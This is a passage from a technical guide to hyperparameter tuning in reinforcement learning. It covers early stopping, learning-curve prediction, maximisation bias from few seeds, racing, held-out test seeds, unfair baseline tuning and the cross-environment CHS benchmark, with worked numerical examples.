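Tang and Zhang prove a much more pessimistic result about black-box methods, which see how well each configuration performs but cannot share data between configurations. Suppose a search has M configurations and T training episodes in total, so an equal split gives each configuration T/M episodes. No black-box method can guarantee, with probability above one half, a policy as good as the best configuration would reach in 2T/M episodes. An equal split is therefore within a factor of two, in episodes, of the best possible guarantee. The proof's only assumption about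 the learning curves is that more training never makes a configuration worse.

The factor of two comes from a counting argument. At most half of the configurations can receive 2T/M episodes each. If one configuration is excellent but looks like all the others until it has run for that many episodes, any search will miss it at least half the time.

The search above has 27 configurations and 8.1 million steps, so an equal split would give each configuration 300,000 steps. Suppose 26 configurations always score 100, and the other scores 100 until 600,000 steps, when it jumps to 2,000. Every run still scores 100 at the first two cuts, so successive halving picks the survivors at random. The good configuration reaches 900,000 steps with probability 3/27, or 11%. Training 13 random configurations to 600,000 steps each would find it 48% of the time.

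The theorem is compatible with what Eimer and colleagues observed. A guarantee has to hold for every possible set of learning curves, so one bad case rules it out. Eimer and colleagues describe what usually happened on a handful of popular tasks, and early stopping can work well on most tasks without a guarantee.

How safely weak runs can be stopped on a new task depends on how much its curves resemble the bad case. A walking robot usually earns some reward for any forward progress, so its early scores are informative. The maze with the key and the door from the previous section is much closer to the bad case. Eimer and colleagues included two small mazes, but an agent can find the exit of a small maze by chance much sooner than that of a large one. Real curves do cross, as they did for the Atari settings that ranked differently at 100,000 and 10 million steps.

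*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured how much crossing curves harm successive halving. Its learners are all supervised, and its curves plot error against the amount of training data rather than training steps. The study ran successive halving on five learners whose curves rarely cross and on five whose curves often do. With few crossings, successive halving almost always chose the best learner or the runner-up. With many crossings, it did so less often, and the chosen learner's final error was further from the best learner's.

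About 14% of the curves in the study's database had an irregular shape, such as an error that rises as the data increase. Regular curves can also cause trouble, as in the robot example, where the curves for the default and the low learning rate both improve smoothly but still cross. The study supports the general mechanism, but it cannot show how often the curves of PPO configurations cross.

### Predicting the rest of a learning curve

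If a run starts slowly but is improving quickly, its learning curve may show this while its score is still low. Some methods therefore use the curve to predict each run's final score, and stop the run if it is unlikely to beat the best result so far. The service that Golovin and colleagues describe has a rule of this kind. When tuning deep networks, it found similarly good configurations in about half the computing time needed without the rule.

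One simple prediction assumes that the remaining gap to the plateau shrinks by a constant factor over each interval. With three evenly spaced scores y₁, y₂ and y₃, let q = (y₃ − y₂) / (y₂ − y₁). If q is between 0 and 1, the predicted plateau is

y₃ + (y₃ − y₂) × q / (1 − q).

For illustrative scores of 1,000, 1,400 and 1,600, q is 0.5 and the predicted plateau is 1,800. The prediction rises to 2,600 if noise adds 100 points to the last score, and falls to 1,533 if noise subtracts 100. Swings of 100 points between evaluations of a single run are common in reinforcement learning.

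The assumed shape is also often wrong. Many reward curves are flat at first, then rise steeply and level off. In the robot example, the run with the low learning rate scores 500, 1,300 and 1,950 at 200,000, 400,000 and 600,000 steps. From these scores, the formula predicts a plateau of about 4,770, almost twice the real final score of 2,400. An early plateau is just as misleading. A robot that has learned only to stand still may have a flat curve for 300,000 steps before it learns to walk, and the flat part doesn't show when the rise will come.

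Nguyen, Schulze and Osborne (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Iterative Learning*, respond to the noise by scoring the whole curve instead of its last few points. Their method, BOIL, multiplies the reward at each training iteration u by a weight

1 / (1 + exp(−g × (u − m)))

and adds up the results. The weight rises from near 0 early in training to near 1 later, with m setting the midpoint and g the steepness. Suppose four iterations have weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. A run with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1,000 gets a score of 990, while a steady run with 800 each time gets 1,992. Looking only at the last reward would favour the first run, which may just have had a lucky spike.

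BOIL then fits a Gaussian process, a common model in Bayesian optimisation, to the scores of different configurations at different run lengths. It chooses the next configuration and its run length together to maximise the expected improvement per unit of training time. It also adds at most 15 intermediate points from each run's learning curve to the model. Adding the whole curve would make the calculation numerically unstable, because neighbouring points are nearly identical.

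Nguyen and colleagues tested BOIL with a DQN variant on CartPole and with A2C, a relative of PPO, on two simulated control tasks. BOIL found good configurations in less time than Hyperband. They argue that noisy early scores can lead Hyperband to eliminate good configurations, which it cannot try again until it draws a new set. But the comparison used BOIL's own curve score, which rewards fast and steady learning. In a separate test against ordinary Bayesian optimisation, both methods' chosen configurations reached similar final performance, but BOIL's agents reached it sooner and more reliably.

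Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2022), in *Gray-Box Gaussian Processes for Automated Reinforcement Learning*, do predict the shape of the curve. Their method, RCGP, uses a generalised logistic curve, which can start flat, rise and level off. Its predicted reward after b units of training is

a + (c − a) / (1 + d × exp(−k × b))^(1/v),

where a and c are the lower and upper levels, k sets the speed of the rise, and d and v adjust its timing and shape. Fitting five numbers to the start of one noisy curve would be hopeless. RCGP instead trains a small neural network to predict all five from the configuration, so every run in the search helps to predict the others. A Gaussian process then combines this predicted curve with the scores observed so far.

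The test covered 5 agents (PPO, A2C, SAC, DDPG and TD3), 22 environments and 8 search methods, including RCGP. Most comparisons had a budget of ten full runs of one million steps. RCGP ranked ahead of random search, ordinary Bayesian optimisation, DEHB and two other methods that use partial runs. It also beat PBT and PB2 in a comparison limited to four full runs. This test was much broader than BOIL's, which used three environments, and it suggests that curve prediction can work on a small budget when configurations share information.

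However, the smoothing used in these experiments hides collapses. RCGP averages rewards over short windows and records the best window so far, so its curves can never fall. The robot run that peaked at 1,900 and ended at 600 would score 1,900. This measure is reasonable for someone who will keep the best saved policy, but not for someone who needs an algorithm that stays stable to the end of training.

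Yan and colleagues note that, in supervised learning, existing curve formulas often do no better than picking the learner with the best latest score. For a search of 27 configurations, successive halving with a cautious first cut is easier to set up and check than curve prediction.

### Safeguards for a small search

The most important safeguard is a minimum run length, which the researcher can set using the pilot runs from the previous section. In the robot example, the configuration that finishes best isn't reliably among the top three of six until 600,000 of the million steps. Training 27 configurations to 600,000 steps and continuing nine to the end takes 19.8 million steps instead of 27 million, so early stopping saves only 27% on a task like this. If most scores are still close to an untrained agent's at the planned first cut, the researcher should postpone the cut.

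Ranking runs by the average of their last five evaluations, rather than the latest one, removes some of the noise, and using more seeds removes more. As an illustration, suppose the cut-off is fixed and a configuration's true score at the first cut is 100 points above it. Single evaluations vary with a standard deviation of 150, and differences between seeds add variation with a standard deviation of 200.

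| Score used at the first cut | Chance of wrongly eliminating the configuration |
|---|---|
| One seed, latest evaluation | 34% |
| One seed, average of five evaluations | 32% |
| Four seeds, average of five evaluations | 17% |

Using four seeds throughout the earlier successive-halving search would raise its total from 8.1 to 32.4 million steps. Using four in the first round and continuing only two of them would take 21.6 million. The researcher should pick those two seeds before seeing any scores, because continuing the best two would let lucky runs inflate the scores in the next round. Using many more than four seeds probably has little benefit, since Eimer and colleagues found that tuning on more than three did not reliably improve results on new ones.

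Researchers can test a stopping rule without training anything new by replaying finished runs, including the pilot runs, and counting how often the rule would have stopped the run that turned out best. Golovin and colleagues did this.

To check the search, the researcher can continue training a few eliminated configurations, as suggested earlier for two-stage searches. In the search with 27 configurations, training three of the 18 eliminated at the first cut to full length would need 7.8 million steps, almost as many as the search. Training them only to 900,000 steps needs 2.4 million and allows a direct comparison with the three finalists. If any of these eliminated configurations beats a finalist, the researcher can repeat the search with the first cut at 300,000 steps.

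An audit this small is likely to detect only a common problem. If six of the 18 eliminated configurations would have beaten a finalist, three random picks include at least one of them 73% of the time. If only one would have, the chance is 17%. The researcher can improve the odds by also continuing a likely slow starter, such as the eliminated configuration with the lowest learning rate, but should report it separately from the random picks.

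## Picking a winner from few seeds

At the end of a search, the researcher usually picks the configuration with the highest average score. When each average comes from a few seeds, that configuration may not be the best one tested, and its average is probably higher than it would be on new seeds.

### Why the winning score is too high

Let μ be a configuration's true average over all possible seeds, and m its average over the seeds tested. Each m is unbiased, so E[m] = μ, where E means the average over repeated experiments. Whatever the seeds turn out to be, the highest m is at least as high as the m of the truly best configuration. The same must hold on average:

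E[highest m] ≥ E[m of the best configuration] = highest μ.

The maximisation bias is the gap between the expected value of the highest average score across seeds and the true mean score of the best configuration. In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, van Hasselt (2013) proved that this bias disappears only if the best configuration has the highest average score every time.

The bias is largest when all the configurations are equally good. For example, nine equally good configurations might each have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 100 points across runs. An average over n seeds then has a standard error of 100/√n, and the highest of nine normal draws lies on average 1.485 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's score is therefore on average 1.485 × 100/√3 = 86 points too high with 3 seeds, and 27 points too high with 30. Testing more configurations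 increases the bias. With 3 seeds, it is about 115 points for 27 equally good configurations and about 145 for 100. In their 2023 guide to experiments, Patterson and colleagues point out that a researcher can raise an algorithm's reported performance this way without changing the algorithm.

Both errors occur when the configurations have different true scores. Suppose one of the nine has a true score of 2,000 and the other eight have 1,900, with the same noise as before.

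| Seeds | Chance of picking the best | Average true score of the pick | Average reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 1,961 | 2,019 |
| 10 | 93% | 1,993 | 2,001 |
| 30 | over 99% | 2,000 | 2,000 |

With 3 seeds, the researcher loses 39 points on average by picking the wrong configuration (the selection regret). The reported score is 19 points above the best configuration's true score and 58 points above the chosen configuration's true score, so a reader who reruns the published configuration will get a score about 58 points lower than the one reported.

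### Wrong rankings in 10,000 simulated papers

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often few seeds lead to a wrong conclusion when comparing four algorithms on six small environments. Two of the algorithms were versions of DQN, with 48 configurations each, and two used a simpler method without neural networks, with 72 each. They ran every configuration 250 times in every environment and took the resulting order of the four tuned algorithms as correct. Then they simulated 10,000 papers by drawing a few of those runs per configuration, and counted how often the order was wrong.

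| Environment | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Any mistake in the order counts as an error, even a swap of two nearly tied algorithms, so some of these errors would matter little in practice. But the simulated papers used runs from the same 250 that defined the correct order, which probably makes the last column look a little too good.

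The simulated papers seem to have used the same runs to choose a configuration and to score it. The ten-run experiment took about 2,208 hours of processor time, and ten runs of every configuration account for all of it, leaving none for rerunning the winners. If so, the table mixes both errors and gives the two simpler algorithms an unfair advantage, because the highest of 72 noisy averages is inflated more than the highest of 48.

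The same study separately measured the loss from choosing the wrong configuration, by subtracting the chosen configuration's true score from the best one's. This difference is selection regret, although the paper calls it overestimation. It shrank towards zero as the number of seeds grew.

### When scores have two peaks

The calculations above are for normally distributed noise, but reinforcement learning scores often cluster around two values, as in the Mountain Car example. When Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on Cartpole 250 times with a standard library's default values, about 70% of the runs scored near 20 and the other 30% near 250, for an average of about 89.

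Three seeds from this distribution give one of four results:

| Good runs out of 3 | Chance | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 20 |
| 1 | 44% | 97 |
| 2 | 19% | 173 |
| 3 | 3% | 250 |

Suppose a search contains eight configurations like this and a ninth that scores 150 every time. The ninth is much better on average, but with 3 seeds it loses whenever any of the others has two or three good runs, which happens 86% of the time. With 30 seeds it loses about 2% of the time.

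Rare failures are harder to notice. On Puddle World, around 5% of DQN runs do very badly, and ten runs contain none of these about 60% of the time. The researcher then sees ten similar scores and concludes that the algorithm is reliable. In an example from Patterson and colleagues' 2023 guide, four ways of calculating a confidence interval from ten such runs all missed the true mean. About 20 runs were enough for resampling to give accurate intervals, and 30 were enough for an accurate average.

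A common response is to use the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to a single odd run, but it would also remove the Puddle World failures from the results, so it is a poor choice if the researcher wants to avoid them.

The choice of statistic can decide the winner. On Cartpole, a step size (learning rate) of 2⁻⁹ had the highest average, 2⁻¹⁰ produced the best runs, and 2⁻⁷ was the least likely to fail completely. Researchers should choose the statistic before looking at the scores. Otherwise, they can pick whichever one makes their results look best.

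### Tuning scores against test scores

Eimer and colleagues tested how many tuning seeds a search needs. They tuned PPO on Acrobot and SAC on Pendulum, scoring each configuration by its average over 1, 3, 5 or 10 seeds. They then trained the winners on new test seeds (ten according to the table's caption, five according to the text). Each cell below gives the tuning score, then the test score. Lower is better.

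| Task and tuning seeds | DEHB | PB2 | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, 1 | 71 / 341 | 305 / 354 | 78 / 137 |
| Acrobot, 3 | 76 / 381 | 301 / 411 | 88 / 99 |
| Acrobot, 5 | 79 / 465 | 229 / 472 | 89 / 117 |
| Acrobot, 10 | 156 / 465 | 405 / 474 | 108 / 100 |
| Pendulum, 1 | 112 / 151 | 78 / 841 | 89 / 168 |
| Pendulum, 3 | 125 / 145 | 133 / 171 | 151 / 159 |
| Pendulum, 5 | 127 / 350 | 134 / 661 | 135 / 398 |
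| Pendulum, 10 | 742 / 319 | 282 / 469 | 145 / 150 |

(The 89 for random search on Pendulum with one seed matches their search over the learning rate alone. The full search scored 144 elsewhere in the paper, so this cell may be a mix-up.)

Increasing the number of tuning seeds from one to three improved the test score in four of the six cases, most of all for PB2 on Pendulum, but increasing it from three to five worsened the score in all six. Eimer and colleagues conclude that averaging over more than three seeds generally hurts because it makes the search problem harder.

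That conclusion needs some caution because the Pendulum results with five seeds vary widely between repeated searches. DEHB's score of 350 has a standard deviation of 418. If there were five searches, as in the related experiment on search spaces, the standard error is about 190, so the rise from 145 is roughly one standard error. Random search goes from 159 to 398 and back to 150, which looks more like one or two failed searches than a trend. Tuning scores should also get somewhat worse with more seeds, since a configuration can no longer win on a single lucky run.

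Some of the gaps are too large for lucky seeds to explain. An Acrobot episode gets one penalty point per step and stops after 500 steps, so a test score of 465 means almost every run failed. If a run either succeeds with a score near 75 or fails with 500, only about 8% of runs succeed, and the chance that all five tuning seeds succeed is about 1 in 260,000. Yet DEHB's searches averaged 79 on their tuning seeds, with hardly any variation between searches. Something else must have differed between tuning and testing, perhaps the length of the runs or how they were scored.

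The larger experiments on simulated robots have the same problem. On Ant, where higher scores are better, the 64-run random search scored 6,344 on its five tuning seeds but only 669 in testing. The 16-run search instead rose from 2,515 in tuning to 5,165 in testing, which maximisation bias cannot cause.

The results strongly support never reporting a tuning score, but they give much weaker support for stopping at three seeds. The checklist in the same paper recommends at least five.

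### More seeds or more configurations

A simple model shows how the split of a fixed budget between seeds and configurations affects the result. Suppose the configurations' true scores are normal with standard deviation τ, and runs of one configuration vary with standard deviation σ. If a search tests M configurations on n seeds each, the winner's true score exceeds that of an average configuration by

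e × τ² / √(τ² + σ²/n),

where e is the expected highest of M standard normal draws. The winner's own score is overstated by e × (σ²/n) / √(τ² + σ²/n). For 60 runs and τ = 100:

| Configurations × seeds | True gain, σ = 100 | True gain, σ = 200 | Overstatement, σ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 × 1 | 164 | 104 | 415 |
| 30 × 2 | 167 | 118 | 236 |
| 20 × 3 | 162 | 122 | 163 |
| 12 × 5 | 149 | 121 | 97 |
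| 6 × 10 | 121 | 107 | 43 |

Over the middle of the table, the split between configurations and seeds hardly changes the true gain, but it greatly changes the overstatement. A search with one or two seeds per configuration can therefore find a good configuration while badly overestimating its performance. Two-peaked scores favour using more seeds per configuration.

The size of τ relative to σ depends on which configurations are included. Omi and colleagues studied learning from fixed datasets and found that scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of 731 algorithm-dataset pairs, or 83% after they removed outlying configurations. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about the same size. Agents that gather their own data probably vary more between seeds, so 92% may be too high for online learning.

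One or two runs are enough to reject a learning rate that wrecks training, but the configurations near the top differ by less than the noise between seeds. Giving both groups the same number of seeds would waste compute.

### Fresh seeds for the winner

The standard remedy for the overstatement is to choose a configuration on the tuning seeds, train it again on separate test seeds, and report only the test scores. Since the test seeds were not used to choose the configuration, their average score is an unbiased estimate of its expected score.

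Two recent papers test their chosen configurations on fresh seeds, at quite different scales. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) tried 30 configurations per method, with 20 seeds each, and then trained the chosen one on fresh seeds. It used 100 seeds for three of its four tasks and 50 for the fourth, where memory was limited. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added 100,000 to every tuning seed so that none could coincide with a test seed. A large offset like this is useful because many programs give parallel copies of an environment consecutive seeds, so runs seeded 0 and 1 may share most of their environments' randomness.

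Eimer and colleagues tuned on seeds 0 to 4 and tested on seeds 5 to 14 in their robot experiments. They recommend publishing both lists and making the same split for anything else that varies, such as game levels or starting positions. The search tool also has its own seed, which is easy to forget.

Rerunning the chosen configuration on fresh seeds does not correct a wrong choice. In the earlier example with 3 tuning seeds, the rerun would average 1,961, although one of the nine configurations scores 2,000. Patterson and colleagues warn that a hundred fresh runs give a narrow confidence interval, which readers may take as certainty about the algorithm's best performance when it applies only to the chosen configuration. They also note that the method discards the first-stage runs when estimating performance, which is a real loss if the budget is small.

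The protection also works only once. If the fresh score is disappointing and the researcher tries the runner-up on the same seeds, those seeds become tuning seeds. The same happens if the researcher runs three finalists on fresh seeds and reports the highest of the three averages.

### Resampling the search

In the 2023 guide, Patterson and colleagues propose an alternative that needs less compute, called bootstrapped two-stage tuning. The researcher runs each configuration N times, say 10. For each configuration, the software draws N of its runs at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It averages each set and records the highest average. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of winning scores without any new training.

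They offer this as a way to overcome maximisation bias, but it can't do that. Over many draws, each configuration's resampled averages have the same mean as its original runs. The inequality from the start of this section then applies again, with the original averages in place of the true ones:

average resampled maximum ≥ original maximum.

The original maximum is already too high on average, and resampling can only leave it unchanged or raise it.

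For example, suppose configuration A has runs scoring 100 and 200, and B has runs scoring 120 and 160, so their averages are 150 and 140. If two runs are redrawn with replacement from each configuration, A's average becomes 100, 150 or 200, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and B's becomes 120, 140 or 160, with the same probabilities. The higher of the two resampled averages has an expected value of about 161, compared with 150 for the higher of the original averages.

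The resampled distribution is still useful because it shows how uncertain the choice is. In the example, B wins 37.5% of the draws, so the researcher has little reason to prefer A. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the configuration with the best score is often not the true optimum. It uses resampled seeds to find a set of competitive configurations at each compute budget, then fits its trends to the whole set.

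To correct the bias as well, the software has to score each winner on runs that were not used to choose it. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues, 2017) does this for supervised learning. Its method resamples the predictions, picks the configuration that does best on the sample, and scores it on the predictions left out of the sample. It repeats this a few hundred times and averages the scores to estimate the winner's performance.

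The same idea should work with runs in place of predictions. A resample of ten runs leaves out about 3.5 of them on average. With only three runs per configuration, 22% of resamples include all three and leave none for scoring. It is then simpler to choose a configuration on two seeds, score it on the third, and rotate which seed is held out.

Scoring on left-out runs tends to give too low an estimate. In the example, choosing on the first run picks B, whose other run scored 160, and choosing on the second picks A, whose other run scored 100. The estimate is the mean of those two scores, 130, which is lower than either configuration's average. Van Hasselt proved that such an estimate is never too high on average, and that it is too low whenever a worse configuration has some chance of being picked. It is unbiased if all the configurations are equally good, which is the case where the plain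 maximum overestimates most.

No method is unbiased in every case. In one earlier study that van Hasselt discusses, a classifier's true error rate was 50%, while the best tuning result was 41.7% and the left-out estimate was 54.2%. In his own curve-fitting test, the left-out estimate was off by 0.190 on average and the plain maximum by 0.018. He suggests calculating both estimates and trusting them more when they agree. Averaging them doesn't solve the problem, because their errors don't reliably cancel.

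A left-out estimate also measures how well the selection procedure works with slightly fewer seeds than the researcher has, rather than how well the winning configuration performs. If the researcher has enough compute, fresh runs of the winner are a better way to estimate its performance.

### Adding seeds only for the contenders

Racing reduces the risk of picking the wrong configuration. The researcher runs every configuration on a few seeds, drops those that are clearly behind, and runs the rest on more seeds. This resembles successive halving, but racing eliminates configurations based on a few full-length runs rather than shortened ones, so a slow starter has time to catch up.

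Tsamardinos and colleagues race configurations in cross-validation. After each part of the data, they test the configurations against the current leader and stop training any that are unlikely to be as good. This typically made the whole procedure two to five times faster.

A simple rule is to drop a configuration when it trails the leader by more than two standard errors of the difference, 2 × σ × √(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation across seeds and n is the number of seeds per configuration. With two or three seeds, a configuration's own standard deviation is almost useless, so σ should be pooled across all configurations. The rule drops slightly too many configurations because the leader's score is usually inflated by luck. If six configurations are equally good and each has two seeds, each has about an 8% chance of being dropped. Such mistakes are more common when scores have two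 peaks, and a researcher who sees this should run every configuration on at least one more seed before dropping any.

Racing can't separate configurations that are nearly equal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each configuration needs about

15.7 × σ² / Δ² seeds.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) lists 16, 44 and 99 seeds as the numbers needed to detect gains of 5, 3 and 2 percentage points, which is consistent with a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds needed. When scores have two peaks because runs either succeed or fail, distinguishing a configuration that succeeds in 70% of runs from one that succeeds in 50% requires about 90 runs of each.

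The closer two configurations are in true performance, the harder they are to tell apart, but the less performance is lost by picking the worse one. With normal noise, the expected regret (the gap multiplied by the chance of choosing wrongly) is at most 0.17 standard errors of the difference, however large the gap is. With a standard deviation of 200 points and four seeds each, that is 24 points. A close finish between two finalists is therefore a problem mainly for someone who wants to say which is better, rather than just get a good agent.

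### Sixty runs

Suppose a researcher has 12 configurations of PPO for a walking robot and has time for 60 full-length runs. At four hours each, the runs take ten days on one machine. The scores are illustrative, with a pooled standard deviation of 200 between seeds.

| Stage | Configurations | New seeds each | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Contenders | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Finalists | 3 | 4 | 12 |
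| Winner, on test seeds | 1 | 12 | 12 |

After two seeds, the standard error of a difference is 200 points, so the researcher drops every configuration more than 400 points behind the leader. Six remain, and the best of the others scores 1,850.

| Configuration | After 2 seeds | After 4 seeds | After 8 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,450 | 2,300 | 2,240 |
| B | 2,380 | 2,400 | 2,340 |
| C | 2,300 | 2,350 | 2,370 |
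| D | 2,250 | 2,100 | – |
| E | 2,150 | 2,050 | – |
| F | 2,100 | 1,950 | – |

After four seeds, the limit falls to 283 points, and D, E and F all trail B by more than that. The leader after the first look, A, keeps losing ground as its lucky start counts for less. The researcher picks C based on all eight seeds.

The 12 fresh runs of C average 2,310, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2,180 to 2,440. The researcher reports this average rather than the 2,370 from the tuning seeds, and lists all 12 scores so readers can see whether any run failed. Racing gave the finalists eight seeds each, whereas an even split of the 48 tuning runs would have given every configuration four, including the six that were already clearly losing after two.

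The result doesn't show that C is better than B. If the true gap is 30 points, telling them apart would take about 700 seeds each, so the last 12 runs are more useful for measuring C.

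## How tuning during development biases comparisons

Fresh test seeds give an unbiased score for a chosen configuration. A comparison between two algorithms can still be unfair, because the inventor of one has usually spent far more effort on it than on the other.

### Unequal tuning

A new method goes through many versions before publication. Its inventor tries different loss functions, abandons variants that don't work, adjusts the learning rate and moves to environments where the method does well. All of this is hyper-parameter search, although few researchers record it as such. They often add the baseline at the end, using default values from public code or searching a small grid. Patterson and colleagues call this problem the designer's curse in their 2023 guide, because researchers know their own algorithm better than anyone else does but know much less about how to tune its competitors.

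To see how large this effect can be, suppose configurations of the new method and of the baseline have the same average true score, with a standard deviation of 100 points between configurations. The inventor tries ten versions of the new method, with nine configurations each, but only nine configurations of the baseline. Without noise, the best of the new method's 90 configurations averages 247 points above the mean, and the best of the baseline's nine averages 149 above it. The new method wins by about 100 points only because the inventor searched ten times as many configurations of it. Fresh seeds won't remove this lead, because the winning configuration's true score is higher.

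Dropping environments has a similar effect. If a new algorithm and a baseline are equally good, and each wins any given environment with probability one half, the new algorithm wins five out of ten environments on average. If its inventor reports only the six most favourable, it wins an average of 4.8 out of six.

Patterson and colleagues give an example from Lunar Lander, a small task in which the agent lands a spacecraft. They imagine a researcher who invents "DeepQ", a simple relative of DQN, and compares it with a public DQN implementation whose default hyper-parameters suit a different environment. DeepQ looks much better. But when Patterson and colleagues retuned DQN for Lunar Lander, it improved so much that the apparent advantage was no longer evidence that DeepQ was the better algorithm.

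Patterson and colleagues also found the problem in a well-known published comparison. The 2018 paper that introduced SAC compared it with DDPG, an older algorithm for continuous actions, on a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah. They repeated this with 30 seeds instead of five. SAC scored lower than in the original paper, and they could match the published average only by adding 10,000 steps of random actions at the start of training. Several examples in the SAC code include these steps, but the paper didn't mention them. They also found a possible bug in one version of the environment, which may have put DDPG at a disadvantage by treating time limits as real endings.

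Their curves still varied more between seeds than the published ones. Selecting the best five of the 30 seeds gave a closer match, but this doesn't show that the original researchers selected seeds. The plots shade the range from the worst run to the best, which is naturally wider with 30 runs than with five.

Finally, they gave DDPG a simpler kind of exploration noise and publicly available hyper-parameter values tuned for this robot. Without the random opening phase, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. The phase helped both algorithms considerably, so a comparison that gives it to only one is unfair. This result is for one robot and doesn't show that DDPG is generally as good as SAC.

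### Why equal grids are only a minimum

The obvious correction is to test the same number of configurations for each algorithm. If one algorithm has one hyper-parameter and another has two, the first might get six values and the second a 3 × 2 grid. Patterson and colleagues consider this a minimum, and Eimer and colleagues ask for the same tuning budget for the new method and its baselines.

A comparison can still favor the new method when both methods are tuned with the same number of configurations. The inventor knows roughly which values work for the new method and can choose all six from that range, while the baseline's six may be too far apart to include a good one. The count also leaves out everything the inventor tried before the final search. However, an equal count may disadvantage an algorithm with more hyper-parameters that matter, since six configurations cover its search space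 less well.

It takes more evidence to show that a baseline fails than to show that a new method can work. One working configuration is enough for the new method, but the baseline might work at a hyper-parameter value nobody tested. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend spending more experimental effort on the baseline than on the new method, even if this gives the baseline a small advantage.

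A researcher can save compute by choosing environments where the baseline's inventors reported good results and using their published configuration. The bias from the inventors' own tuning then favours the baseline. This doesn't help if the new method addresses a problem that those environments don't contain. The researcher then has to retune the baseline, and may also need to change its network or optimiser.

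The researcher can also handicap the new method, for example by giving it a smaller network. If it still wins, the result is more convincing. Adding a random policy and a much simpler learning algorithm to the comparison also helps, because beating a poorly tuned baseline means little if both methods score close to random.

Tuning can also bias ablations, which remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it matters. If the researcher tuned the agent with the component in place, the remaining hyper-parameters may be poorly suited to the agent without it. A drop in performance could then disappear after retuning.

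### One configuration for every environment

Tuning an algorithm separately for each environment can make it look reliable when it only works after a new search every time. Patterson and colleagues designed the Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark (CHS) to expose this. It allows each algorithm only one configuration for a whole set of environments:

1. Run every configuration in every environment on a few seeds, such as three.
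2. Put the scores on a common scale. A run's new score is the share of all runs in that environment, across every algorithm and configuration, that did worse.
3. Average each configuration's new scores over the environments, and keep the best configuration of each algorithm.
4. Run the chosen configurations on many more seeds in every environment, and report those results.

For step 2, if the only four runs in an environment have returns of 100, 200, 300 and 1,000, their new scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

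Patterson and colleagues tested the CHS with the four algorithms and six small environments from their simulated papers. They simulated using it 10,000 times, with three runs for tuning and 250 for the final evaluation, and got the correct overall order of the algorithms every time. Three runs per environment were enough for tuning because each configuration's score was averaged over all six environments, or 18 runs. If the noise is similar in every environment, the standard error of that average is about 2.4 times smaller than that of three runs in one environment.

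The whole experiment took 1,762 hours of processor time, compared with 2,208 hours for separate tuning with ten runs of every configuration. About 1,100 of the 1,762 hours went into the final evaluation, so "three runs" refers only to the runs used to choose configurations.

The perfect record looks more impressive than it is when compared with the error rates of up to 54% for three runs in the previous section, because those rates count wrong orders in individual environments, which are harder to get right than one overall order. The order within individual environments also varied between simulated uses of the CHS. The four algorithms would have been harder to rank if their overall scores had been closer together.

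Using a single configuration lowered performance substantially. DeepQ (here, DQN with a different loss function) seemed dependable when tuned separately for each environment. With one configuration for all six, it did worse than random actions in Cliff World and Lunar Lander. In some simulated experiments, algorithms' scores fell by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two algorithms without neural networks lost more than the two with them. Patterson and colleagues attribute this to the larger grids used for the algorithms without networks, which had 72 configurations instead of 48. With more configurations to choose from, separate tuning has more chances to find one that suits each environment.

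The main objection is that the CHS measures how well one setting works across tasks, rather than the best performance an algorithm can achieve on each. Someone who will train one robot, and can tune for it, doesn't need the same values to work on Lunar Lander. The CHS would rank an algorithm low if the algorithm needed a different learning rate for each task, even if finding that rate took only three runs.

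However, the scale can understate large drops in performance. In the example above, a drop from 1,000 to 300 lowers the scaled score no more than a drop from 300 to 200, so a configuration can fail badly in one environment and still have the best average, as DeepQ's did. In this study, choosing configurations by their score in their worst environment, rather than by their average, gave very similar results.

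Researchers can save compute by tuning on a subset of the environments, as Atari researchers do when they tune on five games. Patterson and colleagues simulated this by tuning on two random environments out of six and evaluating on all six. The ranking of the algorithms changed greatly between simulations, even though every configuration had 100 tuning runs per environment. More seeds could not fix this, because the result depended mostly on which of the 15 possible pairs of environments the simulation used. The six tasks have little in common, so tuning on a subset might work better within a family of similar environments.

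The CHS is also practical on larger tasks. Patterson and colleagues used it to compare two kinds of exploration noise for DDPG on 28 simulated control tasks. They tried 36 configurations with three runs per task, then ran the chosen configurations 30 times per task. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, in which successive disturbances are correlated, was better than independent Gaussian noise on only ten of the 28 tasks, and the overall difference was negligible. Switching to Gaussian noise may therefore have contributed little to DDPG's improvement on Half-Cheetah, though an average over 28 tasks can hide a difference on one of them.

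### Tuning over the agent's whole lifetime

Some agents, such as one controlling a water treatment plant, must keep learning for as long as they operate. Researchers usually test such agents in simulation by running every configuration for the whole experiment and reporting the best. This choice relies on information that nobody would have before a real deployment, including how each configuration copes with changes late in the agent's life.

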